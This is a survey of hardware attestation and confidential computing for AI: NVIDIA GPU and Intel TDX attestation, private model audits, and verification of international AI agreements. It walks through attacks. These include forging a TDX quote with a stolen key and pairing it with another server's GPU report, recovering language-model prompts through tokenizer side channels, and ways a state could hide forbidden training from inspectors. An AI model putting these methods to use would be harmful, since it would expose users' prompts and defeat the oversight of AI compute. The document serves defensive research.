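A model that is too large for one GPU has to run on several, which exchange data over fast connections called NVLink. NVIDIA's first software for the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, did not support using several GPUs together in protected mode. A later version did, but left NVLink unencrypted because encryption would have slowed it down. The next generation, Blackwell, extended the encryption to NVLink, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

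NVIDIA also plans to support trusted I/O on Blackwell, in which trusted firmware on the CPU checks the GPU's identity and measurements, then lets the GPU use the virtual machine's private memory directly. This would make the staging buffer unnecessary. Gu and colleagues report that both generations still relied on staging buffers as of version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux gained its first support for trusted I/O in February 2026.

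NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on the CPU for attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a customer checking a TDX quote together with the GPU's report, and *C8s* calls the CPU "the attestation trust anchor".

### Which key supports which claim

Before sending a prompt to a model, a cautious customer wants to confirm five things:

| Claim | Evidence | Key behind it |
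|---|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine | Certificates that lead back to NVIDIA | GPU's |
| Its firmware is known | Measurements that match NVIDIA's list | GPU's |
| It is in protected mode | The GPU's signed report | GPU's |
| It belongs to this virtual machine | Approved software in the machine obtained the report from its own GPU | CPU's |
| The virtual machine runs this program | Measurements in the CPU's quote | CPU's |

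In the NVIDIA forum thread *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, a user asked whether the GPU's report could identify the program or model that had run on it. The records that Gu and colleagues describe cannot identify either, because they cover the GPU's firmware and configuration. The customer has to rely on the CPU's quote to identify the program.

The fourth claim also depends on the CPU, though less obviously. The driver and the GPU share secret keys, so software in the virtual machine can verify that it has a protected connection to a GPU. A remote customer took no part in that exchange. A GPU report with the right nonce shows the customer only that a genuine GPU somewhere signed it recently. To conclude that the GPU belongs to this virtual machine, the customer relies on the CPU's quote, which identifies the machine's software as software that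 would accept a report only from its own GPU. If the quote is false, the customer can't draw that conclusion.

### A GPU report from another computer

After stealing a PCK from an Intel server, Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, Phala Network's software for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They targeted two applications, one that hosted Jupyter notebooks, which are interactive documents for running code, and one that gave users access to a language model. By presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, they got both applications to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

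The researchers' poster doesn't list the steps, but the contents of the two reports suggest how such an attack works. Suppose that an attacker has an ordinary computer, and can also use a second computer with a genuine H100 in protected mode:

1. The customer sends a nonce to the ordinary computer.
2. The attacker passes the nonce to the second computer, and its GPU signs a report containing it.
3. The attacker writes a TDX quote with the measurements of the approved software, and signs it using an attestation key certified with the stolen PCK.
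4. The customer checks both. The GPU's report is genuine and recent, and the signatures on the quote lead back to Intel. The customer sends the prompt to the ordinary computer, where the attacker can read it.

Nothing in the GPU's report identifies the virtual machine that the GPU serves. Intel Trust Authority collects the CPU and GPU results in one token, but that would not necessarily expose the substitution, because each piece of evidence would pass its own check.

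It would be hard to add a reliable link. The GPU could sign an identifier for the virtual machine, but it would have to get the identifier from the computer it is in. An attacker who controls that computer's software could supply the identifier that appears in the forged quote. Customers could instead keep a list of which GPU belongs in which server, since each GPU and PCK has its own certificate. This would stop a thief from combining one server's CPU key with another server's GPU, but it would not stop a dishonest owner whose own server is on the list.

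The experiment did not extract a key from the GPU or reveal a flaw in NVIDIA's signatures. Gu and colleagues mention other research on NVIDIA GPUs, including attacks that used electromagnetic emissions, caches or injected code, but they do not describe any of these attacks as yielding a device key. Most of the attacks assume that the attacker can already use the same GPU as the victim.

Chuang and colleagues do not report any response from NVIDIA. They say that since they disclosed the attack, projects that rely on TEEs seem to have begun asking for evidence that a server is in a secure cloud data centre. Some are also introducing lists of approved CPUs.

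### Recovering prompts without a forged quote

A customer can also lose secrets when both reports are genuine. In *TDXRay* (2026), Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues used only software on the host to recover users' prompts to a language model running in a TDX virtual machine. They never read the virtual machine's encrypted memory directly.

The leak occurs before the model runs. A program called a tokenizer splits the prompt into short strings and looks up a number for each one. In llama.cpp, the software that the researchers attacked, the tokenizer keeps its strings in thousands of short lists. It uses a public formula to choose a list, then searches that list until it finds the string. The memory locations it reads therefore depend on what the user wrote.

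The host can follow these visits using two signals:

- **Pages.** TDX lets the hypervisor temporarily block pages of the virtual machine's memory, which it needs to do when moving the machine to another server. If the machine touches a blocked page, the hypervisor learns which page it was. By unblocking one page at a time, the host obtains a list of the pages in order.
- **Cache lines.** Each page has 64 cache lines. To find out which lines the machine used, the host tries to read them in a transaction using TSX, which SGAxe had also exploited. It cannot see the data, but the transaction fails if the virtual machine has left that line in the L1 cache.

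For example, when the tokenizer looks up "Hello", it first passes "PAINT", which is earlier in the same list. For "World", it passes "Gener" and "thereum". After each lookup it touches another page, which the host uses as a marker. The host sees "PAINT, Hello, marker, Gener, thereum, World, marker" and takes the last string before each marker.

The attacker must first find out where the strings are. In Meta's Llama 3.2, 128,256 strings were spread over 2,175 pages. The researchers sent prompts that repeated a known string, then doubled the repetitions and looked for pages whose visits also about doubled. This took roughly six hours, but an attacker would have to repeat it only after the program restarted.

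They then tested the attack on small versions of Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, observing each prompt only once. One test used 500 single-sentence questions, and the other used 500 invented personal profiles:

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the original question | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered exactly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
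| Profiles with the Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The similarity score is based on how many characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the recovered text. For the questions, the researchers used another language model to separate the prompt from fragments that the tokenizer had also looked up. The virtual machine had a single processor core, and the researchers had already located the strings, so an attack on a busy commercial service might be less accurate.

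The models in these tests ran on the CPU, but Hornetz and colleagues argue that moving them to a protected GPU would not help, because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU. The attacker needs to know the tokenizer's vocabulary but not the model's weights. Companies often build private models from public ones and keep the same vocabulary.

In TDXRay, the host reads the questions sent to a program while the program gives its normal answers. The attack does not involve a stolen attestation key or a false measurement, and the CPU's quote correctly identifies the program. A customer can therefore still rely on the quote to know which model is running, but not to keep prompts secret from the server's owner.

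Intel excludes such side channels from TDX's threat model, as it did with SGX. In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and companies that use confidential computing for AI, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Developers can repair the tokenizer without waiting for new hardware. The researchers tested a lookup that accesses memory in the same way whatever the string is, an approach Signal already uses for contact discovery. Each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds, far less than the model needs to answer a short prompt. Other code may leak too, and the researchers say an attacker could adapt their method to steal the model's answers. With attestation, customers who know the measurements of the repaired software can refuse to send prompts to a machine that runs anything else.

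## Which SGX failures carry over to AI verification

A party that uses attestation to check a claim about AI may need secrecy, honest reporting, or both. The attack on prompts in TDX virtual machines broke secrecy, yet the quote still correctly identified the program. A stolen attestation key can break both. How much an SGX failure matters for AI depends on which of these the check requires and who has a reason to cheat. In proposals for AI verification, the prover is the party making a claim about its machines, and the verifier is the party that must decide whether to believe it.

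### Testing a model without seeing it

An AI developer may refuse to give an outside auditor its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The auditor may refuse to give the developer its test questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both send their material to an enclave on a cloud company's machine:

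1. The enclave starts from a published software image, generates a pair of keys, and obtains a signed attestation that includes the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. Each then encrypts their material so that only the enclave can read it.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps the model and the test code from interfering with anything else.
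4. It publishes the score in a public log, with a signed statement linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
5. When a user later sends a prompt, another enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the log, and returns the answer with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

Their prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolation system. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with 202 on an unprotected GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the slowdown came from using a CPU, since an unprotected CPU produced 2.04 tokens per second. The researchers expect that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times.

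In this proposal, the cloud company owns the machine, while the developer and the auditor have a reason to cheat. The claim needs both secrecy and honest reporting. If the developer ran the audit in its own data centre, the machine's owner would have a reason to cheat, and the protection would be much weaker.

Some proposals have narrower aims. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) aims to provide evidence that an AI agent ran with a particular safety check, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to a system that helps assess grant applications. Both mainly need whoever runs the system to report honestly. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle ensure this without trusted hardware, but *Proof-of-Guardrail* describes them as requiring too much computation to be practical for AI.

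Few customers can use any of this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered NVIDIA's confidential computing through their APIs.

### Reports from one state to another

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), considers rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. States might agree, for example, not to deploy a powerful model widely until they have tested whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. One way to verify compliance would be for the chips to sign workload certificates, which could attest that a model came from particular code and data, or that a particular model produced some text.

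The verifier would also need a complete set of certificates, because a prover could submit accurate certificates for its permitted work and delete the rest. SGX did not have this problem with film players, because the studio's server needed to check only one program on the PC. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has made. Each certificate could also record how many chip-hours the work took, so that the verifier could compare the total with what the prover's chips could have done. The software that makes the certificates would have to run at all times, whereas an SGX measurement describes a program only as it was at startup.

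In AI verification, the prover owns the machines, controls their operating systems, has a state's resources and is the party with a reason to cheat. The verifier mainly needs honest reporting, while the prover wants to keep its models and data secret from the verifier.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study, adds a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The prover's own machines would produce only cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix what the data was without revealing it. The prover would later bring selected data to the neutral site and show that it matched the commitments. The verifier could then run secret tests on it there. The arrangement needs both secrecy and honest reporting, and either side might try to cheat. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules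 on data centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says TEEs are better suited to checks on a single GPU than to whole training runs, because NVIDIA's protected mode did not cover several GPUs at once. NVIDIA's later software does, so that reason is out of date. But a large training run uses thousands of GPUs spread over many servers, and each server has its own attestation key that a dishonest owner could attack.

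### Purpose-built hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, new security hardware for AI chips. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it, each powerful chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. This processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data transfers, prove to outsiders what the chip was doing, and stop it from exceeding agreed limits.

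*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers modules for new chips and modules that engineers could add to existing chips. The design assumes that the owner may attack the hardware, an assumption Intel dropped when it moved SGX to servers. But *Toward a Global Regime* calls the modules conceptual, so they have no track record yet to compare with SGX's.

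| Proposal | Who owns the machine | Who may want to cheat | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluation | Cloud company | Developer or auditor | Secrecy and honest reporting |
| Workload certificates | Prover | Prover | Honest reporting; secrecy from the verifier |
| Neutral data centre | Both sides jointly | Either side | Secrecy and honest reporting |
| FlexHEG | Prover | Prover | Honest reporting and enforcement; secrecy from the verifier |

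### Software flaws and slow patches

Attacks like Foreshadow, which stole attestation keys using software alone, could happen again. A separate security processor protects NVIDIA's GPU key from attacks on shared caches, but on Intel servers the verifier still depends on an SGX enclave for the CPU's quote. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies.

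An evaluation's secret questions can also leak without a stolen key. The *Attestable Audits* prototype uses llama.cpp, whose tokenizer leaked prompts from TDX virtual machines. The prototype runs on Nitro, where nobody has shown that attack, but Schnabl and colleagues say their protocol is compatible with TDX. Anyone who builds a TDX version would need to fix the tokenizer first, or the machine's host might read the auditor's questions.

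Microcode can fix many of these flaws, but the verifier has to decide how long to accept unpatched machines. CyberLink accepted unpatched PCs because it did not want to lose customers. A state's officials might prefer a generous grace period because rejecting a rival's unpatched servers could amount to accusing it of breaking the agreement. But a dishonest prover, unlike a cloud company that normally wants to patch its servers, would gain from the delay and could use the time to extract keys.

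DCAP's early security data would help the verifier spot unpatched servers sooner. The parties could also write a patching deadline into the agreement before anyone knows whose machines will miss it.

Some flaws can't be patched, so the only fix is to replace the hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### A vendor under one side's jurisdiction

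*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable* notes that attestation evidence is only as trustworthy as the hardware vendor's attestation infrastructure. Relying on the vendor may be acceptable for a company auditing an AI model, but it is much harder to accept in an agreement between the United States and China, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American.

If China wanted to check an American data centre, the US government could compel Intel to help it forge quotes that passed every check. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, discusses one legal route, the national security letter, which lets the US government demand records and forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The author calls the idea of obtaining processor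 keys this way speculative, though Intel does keep the root keys from which it could derive them.

If the United States checks a Chinese data centre with the same hardware, it has less reason to doubt Intel's certificates. China would worry that the chips might contain hidden functions for spying, and that Intel could refuse to certify honest machines or to send them updates.

Giving China the chip's design would help only if China could also confirm that the factory had followed it. Harack and colleagues say it is infeasible to examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues propose taking apart a random sample of chips, layer by layer, and scanning it. They also note that the parties would have to prevent an untrusted designer from abusing its power to sign firmware updates. Harack and colleagues suggest that the two sides could make simple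 verification devices together, using older manufacturing methods. This would not work for AI chips, which need the most advanced methods to be competitive.

### Agreements that last longer than a chip's support

When Intel closed IAS, a film service could tell its customers to use newer hardware. But two states might be unable to replace their AI chips with only a few months' notice, and they might disagree about who should pay.

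DCAP removes part of this problem. A verifier that saves a quote with the certificates and security data from the same day can check the signatures again years later without asking Intel. The verifier still needs the vendor for current certificates and revocation lists, and fixes to new flaws. The parties could require the vendor to provide these for the life of the agreement, or give the work to a joint organisation, though an organisation with the vendor's signing keys could also vouch for fake machines.

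Secrets are harder to protect over time than reports. On Secret Network, one stolen master key could expose years of old transactions. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, each enclave makes new keys and stores nothing permanently, so an attacker who steals an attestation key after the audit can't use it to decrypt what the developer uploaded. But if someone copied the weights during the audit, no later patch can make them secret again.

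A treaty could create a larger target, because the prover may have to keep detailed records for years so the verifier can check them. Anyone who later broke the encryption on a copy of these records could read them. By contrast, a thief can't use a stolen attestation key to change an honest report that the verifier logged before the theft. But investigators may not know when the key was stolen, and would then have to doubt every report it could have signed.

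### One stolen key among 1,000 hosts

EPID's anonymous group keys are the SGX failure least likely to return, because DCAP and NVIDIA both give each device its own certificate.

A state declares 1,000 AI servers, or hosts, which together have 24,000 host-hours a day, and promises to account for every hour they work. It secretly wants to use some of that time for forbidden training, and it has extracted the attestation key from one host.

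| What the verifier accepts | What the state can do with one stolen key |
|---|---|
| Unlinkable group signatures | Account falsely for all 24,000 host-hours |
| Group signatures with a fixed pseudonym | Account falsely for 24 host-hours |
| A machine certificate from any genuine server | Account falsely for 24 host-hours, with a key from a server anywhere |
| A machine certificate on an agreed inventory | Account falsely for 24 host-hours, but only with a key from a declared host |

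A pseudonym or a certificate ties all the reports made with the stolen key to one machine, so those reports can account for at most 24 hours of one machine's work per day. One stolen key can therefore hide only 0.1% of the total.

The state can steal more keys, and it would need 100 of them to hide 10% of the work. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so 100 servers would take about 25 hours, plus the time needed to open them and attach the equipment. The same equipment could be enough for all of them. Machine certificates therefore make cheating harder, but still well within a state's abilities.

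The inventory determines where that work must happen. Without an inventory, the state can buy 100 servers of the same type and extract their keys in a private laboratory. If the verifier accepts only the 1,000 listed certificates, the state has to tamper with declared hosts, which inspectors can visit. The verifier will also notice if a listed host sends no report. According to the same post, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already limited who could run a node or began to do so.

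If a state declares 1,000 hosts, an inventory of them cannot reveal a 1,001st. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem and suggest tracking a random sample of chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

### The failures compared

Extracting keys with an interposer is the most serious failure for treaties, because no microcode update can prevent it and the prover has private access to the machines. The risk is much smaller for an evaluation in a well-guarded cloud, if the verifier accepts quotes only from that cloud.

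| SGX failure | Evaluation in a guarded cloud | Reports from a state's own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Software extraction | Can recur until the cloud company patches | Can recur, and the owner may delay the patch |
| Anonymous group keys | Avoidable with machine certificates | Avoidable with machine certificates |
| Dependence on the vendor | Recurs, but many customers may accept it | Recurs, and is severe if one side controls the vendor |
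| Late patches | Recur, though the operator usually wants to patch | Recur, and a dishonest owner benefits |
| Physical extraction | Unlikely if the operator is honest | Recurs on current servers |
| Retroactive loss of secrecy | Affects weights and questions that leaked during the test | Affects stored records |
| End of support | Customers can move to newer machines | Recurs if the agreement outlasts the chips |

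### When the prover owns the building

Several new projects try to show where an attested machine is or who controls it. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Zmijewski and Beaney, July 2026) is a draft standard for one of these projects, from Intel. A Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that a particular SGX or TDX machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier matches the machine's identifier in the endorsement with the one in its attestation. If the owner resets the machine's SGX keys, the machine gets a new identifier and the old endorsement no longer applies.

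This would be useful in a cloud. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google did not sign any such statement for its TDX virtual machines, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on a server at home and produce an attestation that looked the same as one from Google's data centre. Intel's tools for the new endorsements were not yet available when the paper was written.

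The endorsement adds little beyond an inventory when the prover owns the building. It would correctly identify the state as the machine's owner, but the state is the party the verifier suspects.

*Proof of Cloud* proposes a stronger link called Data Center Execution Assurance. The server's TPM, which the cloud company has certified, records the software that starts on the machine. TDX separately measures the confidential virtual machine. The verifier compares the measurements that appear in both sets of evidence and checks that both sets are recent. In the version for rented physical servers, the TPM releases a signing key only if the expected host software has started, and the virtual machine includes a hash of the matching public key in its TDX quote. An attacker then can't easily combine a quote from one machine with TPM evidence from another.

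The design trusts the cloud company to certify its TPMs honestly and to leave the hardware alone. The researchers exclude physical tampering from their analysis and argue that the company would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by tampering. This is a sensible assumption about a large cloud company with many customers, but it does not hold for a state that wants to hide a military project.

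A separate project, also called Proof of Cloud, keeps a registry of machines whose location people have checked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes three planned levels. At the first, witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. The second would add the TPM evidence described above, and the third would add continuous monitoring. Only the first was operating, and the author doubted that it could cover large numbers of processors. Witnesses from a rival state could use the same method to inventory machines, but they would learn little about what the owner did after they left.

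### Seals and inspections

Occasional inspections are not enough, because a server's owner needs the interposer for only a short time and can remove it before the next visit. A tamper-evident enclosure would show visible damage if someone opened it, so inspectors could look for evidence of past tampering as well as equipment that is still attached. A tamper-proof enclosure is supposed to prevent access altogether, which is harder.

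Suppose that the state has broken the seals on 100 of the 1,000 hosts in the example. Inspectors who check 50 hosts at random have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one broken seal, but only a 5% chance if the state has opened a single host. Random inspection is therefore likely to detect large-scale cheating but will probably miss a single theft, which machine certificates have already made less valuable.

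Keys stolen before the first inspection need a different remedy. Inspectors could watch the owner reset a server's keys and register new ones, then immediately seal the server and list only the new certificate in the inventory. Any keys stolen earlier would then fail the verifier's check. Repairs would complicate this, because technicians have to open servers to replace faulty memory, and someone from the other side would need to watch and reseal them.

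Baker and colleagues propose security cameras and random checks of the enclosures, following the practice of nuclear inspectors. The prover's staff could accompany visiting inspectors to prevent spying. These measures need development, and the RAND paper lists a suitable tamper-proof server enclosure among the things engineers have yet to design and make. Harack and colleagues likewise assume that both sides will inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously, even in their version that uses confidential computing. In both studies, inspectors still need access to the building even with enclaves.

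### Several vendors

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit separately on several companies' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes reports harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking each of three systems, they have a 0.1% chance of being able to forge matching reports from all three. But if each system receives the model's weights, the attacker has about a 27% chance of stealing them from at least one.

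The chances of each vendor's hardware being compromised may not be independent. Intel and AMD servers are both open to interposer attacks, and both companies are subject to US law. Adding AMD to an Intel system would protect against a flaw that affects only Intel, but would do much less against a state that owns the servers or against the US government. Adding a Chinese vendor would bring in a different jurisdiction, though each side would still have to decide how much to trust the other's hardware.

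### Checks that do not rely on enclaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, want to avoid making either side trust the other's chips. They propose a device on every link between an AI data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device removes places where the prover could hide messages, such as the timing of data packets and unused fields in their headers. Where it needs random numbers, both sides generate them jointly, so that neither can choose them.
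2. It computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of the light on the verifier's line. The prover can then check that the device is sending nothing except the correct hashes.
4. The prover stores the original data. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the prover must supply the matching data to a secure computer facility.
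5. The facility repeats the computation to see whether the declared work really produced that data.

The verifier doesn't have to check everything. If the prover has falsified a fraction *p* of the records and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

With 0.1% of the records false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detection.

The method avoids the problem of stolen attestation keys, but it does not directly detect forbidden work inside the data centre. It aims only to stop the prover from secretly sending out the results. Guards or sensors must ensure there are no hidden cables or radio links. Repeating an AI computation exactly is also difficult, and a prover could hide information in small differences between runs. Cankaya and colleagues present a design that they expect a small team of engineers could turn into a demonstration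 device in a few months.

Baker and colleagues describe other checks made from outside the chip. Sensors could measure whether a data centre uses more power than its declared work requires, and trusted chips could rerun random parts of a training run. Both provide indirect evidence, so they would probably miss a small amount of undeclared work. Baker and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence agencies. Human sources are unpredictable, but states could begin questioning them without waiting for new hardware.

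### The case for keeping enclaves

Without attestation, a prover can cheat by typing a false report. With machine certificates and a sealed inventory, hiding a tenth of the work in the 1,000-host example would take physical attacks on 100 servers. The state would also have to deceive the inspectors and keep everyone involved from talking. Baker and colleagues point out that technical and human checks work together, since technicians who know about tampering could become whistleblowers. A small, carefully chosen team might still manage it, but with a higher risk of discovery than without attestation.

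Enclaves also provide information that outside sensors can't. Baker and colleagues think that security features in AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, because these features have direct access to the code and data. Harack and colleagues value confidential computing partly because some leading chips already have it. They recommend using it alongside commitments from network hardware, so that a forger would have to defeat two systems with different roots of trust.

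Baker and colleagues note that confidential computing may encrypt traffic between chips, which would prevent a network device inside the cluster from reading it. The prover could disclose the keys to chips that it supervises, or use confidential computing only for occasional tests on a few machines. The second option lets the network device read traffic during normal work but loses most of the continuous evidence from enclaves.

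Enclaves are better suited to the neutral data centre, where neither state can open a server without the other's guards seeing it. This restores the physical protection that Intel and AMD assume. An enclave could then keep the verifier's tests and the prover's model apart, and protect both from a remote attacker. The states would still need to agree on a vendor, or run the tests on hardware from both countries and accept the greater risk to secrecy.
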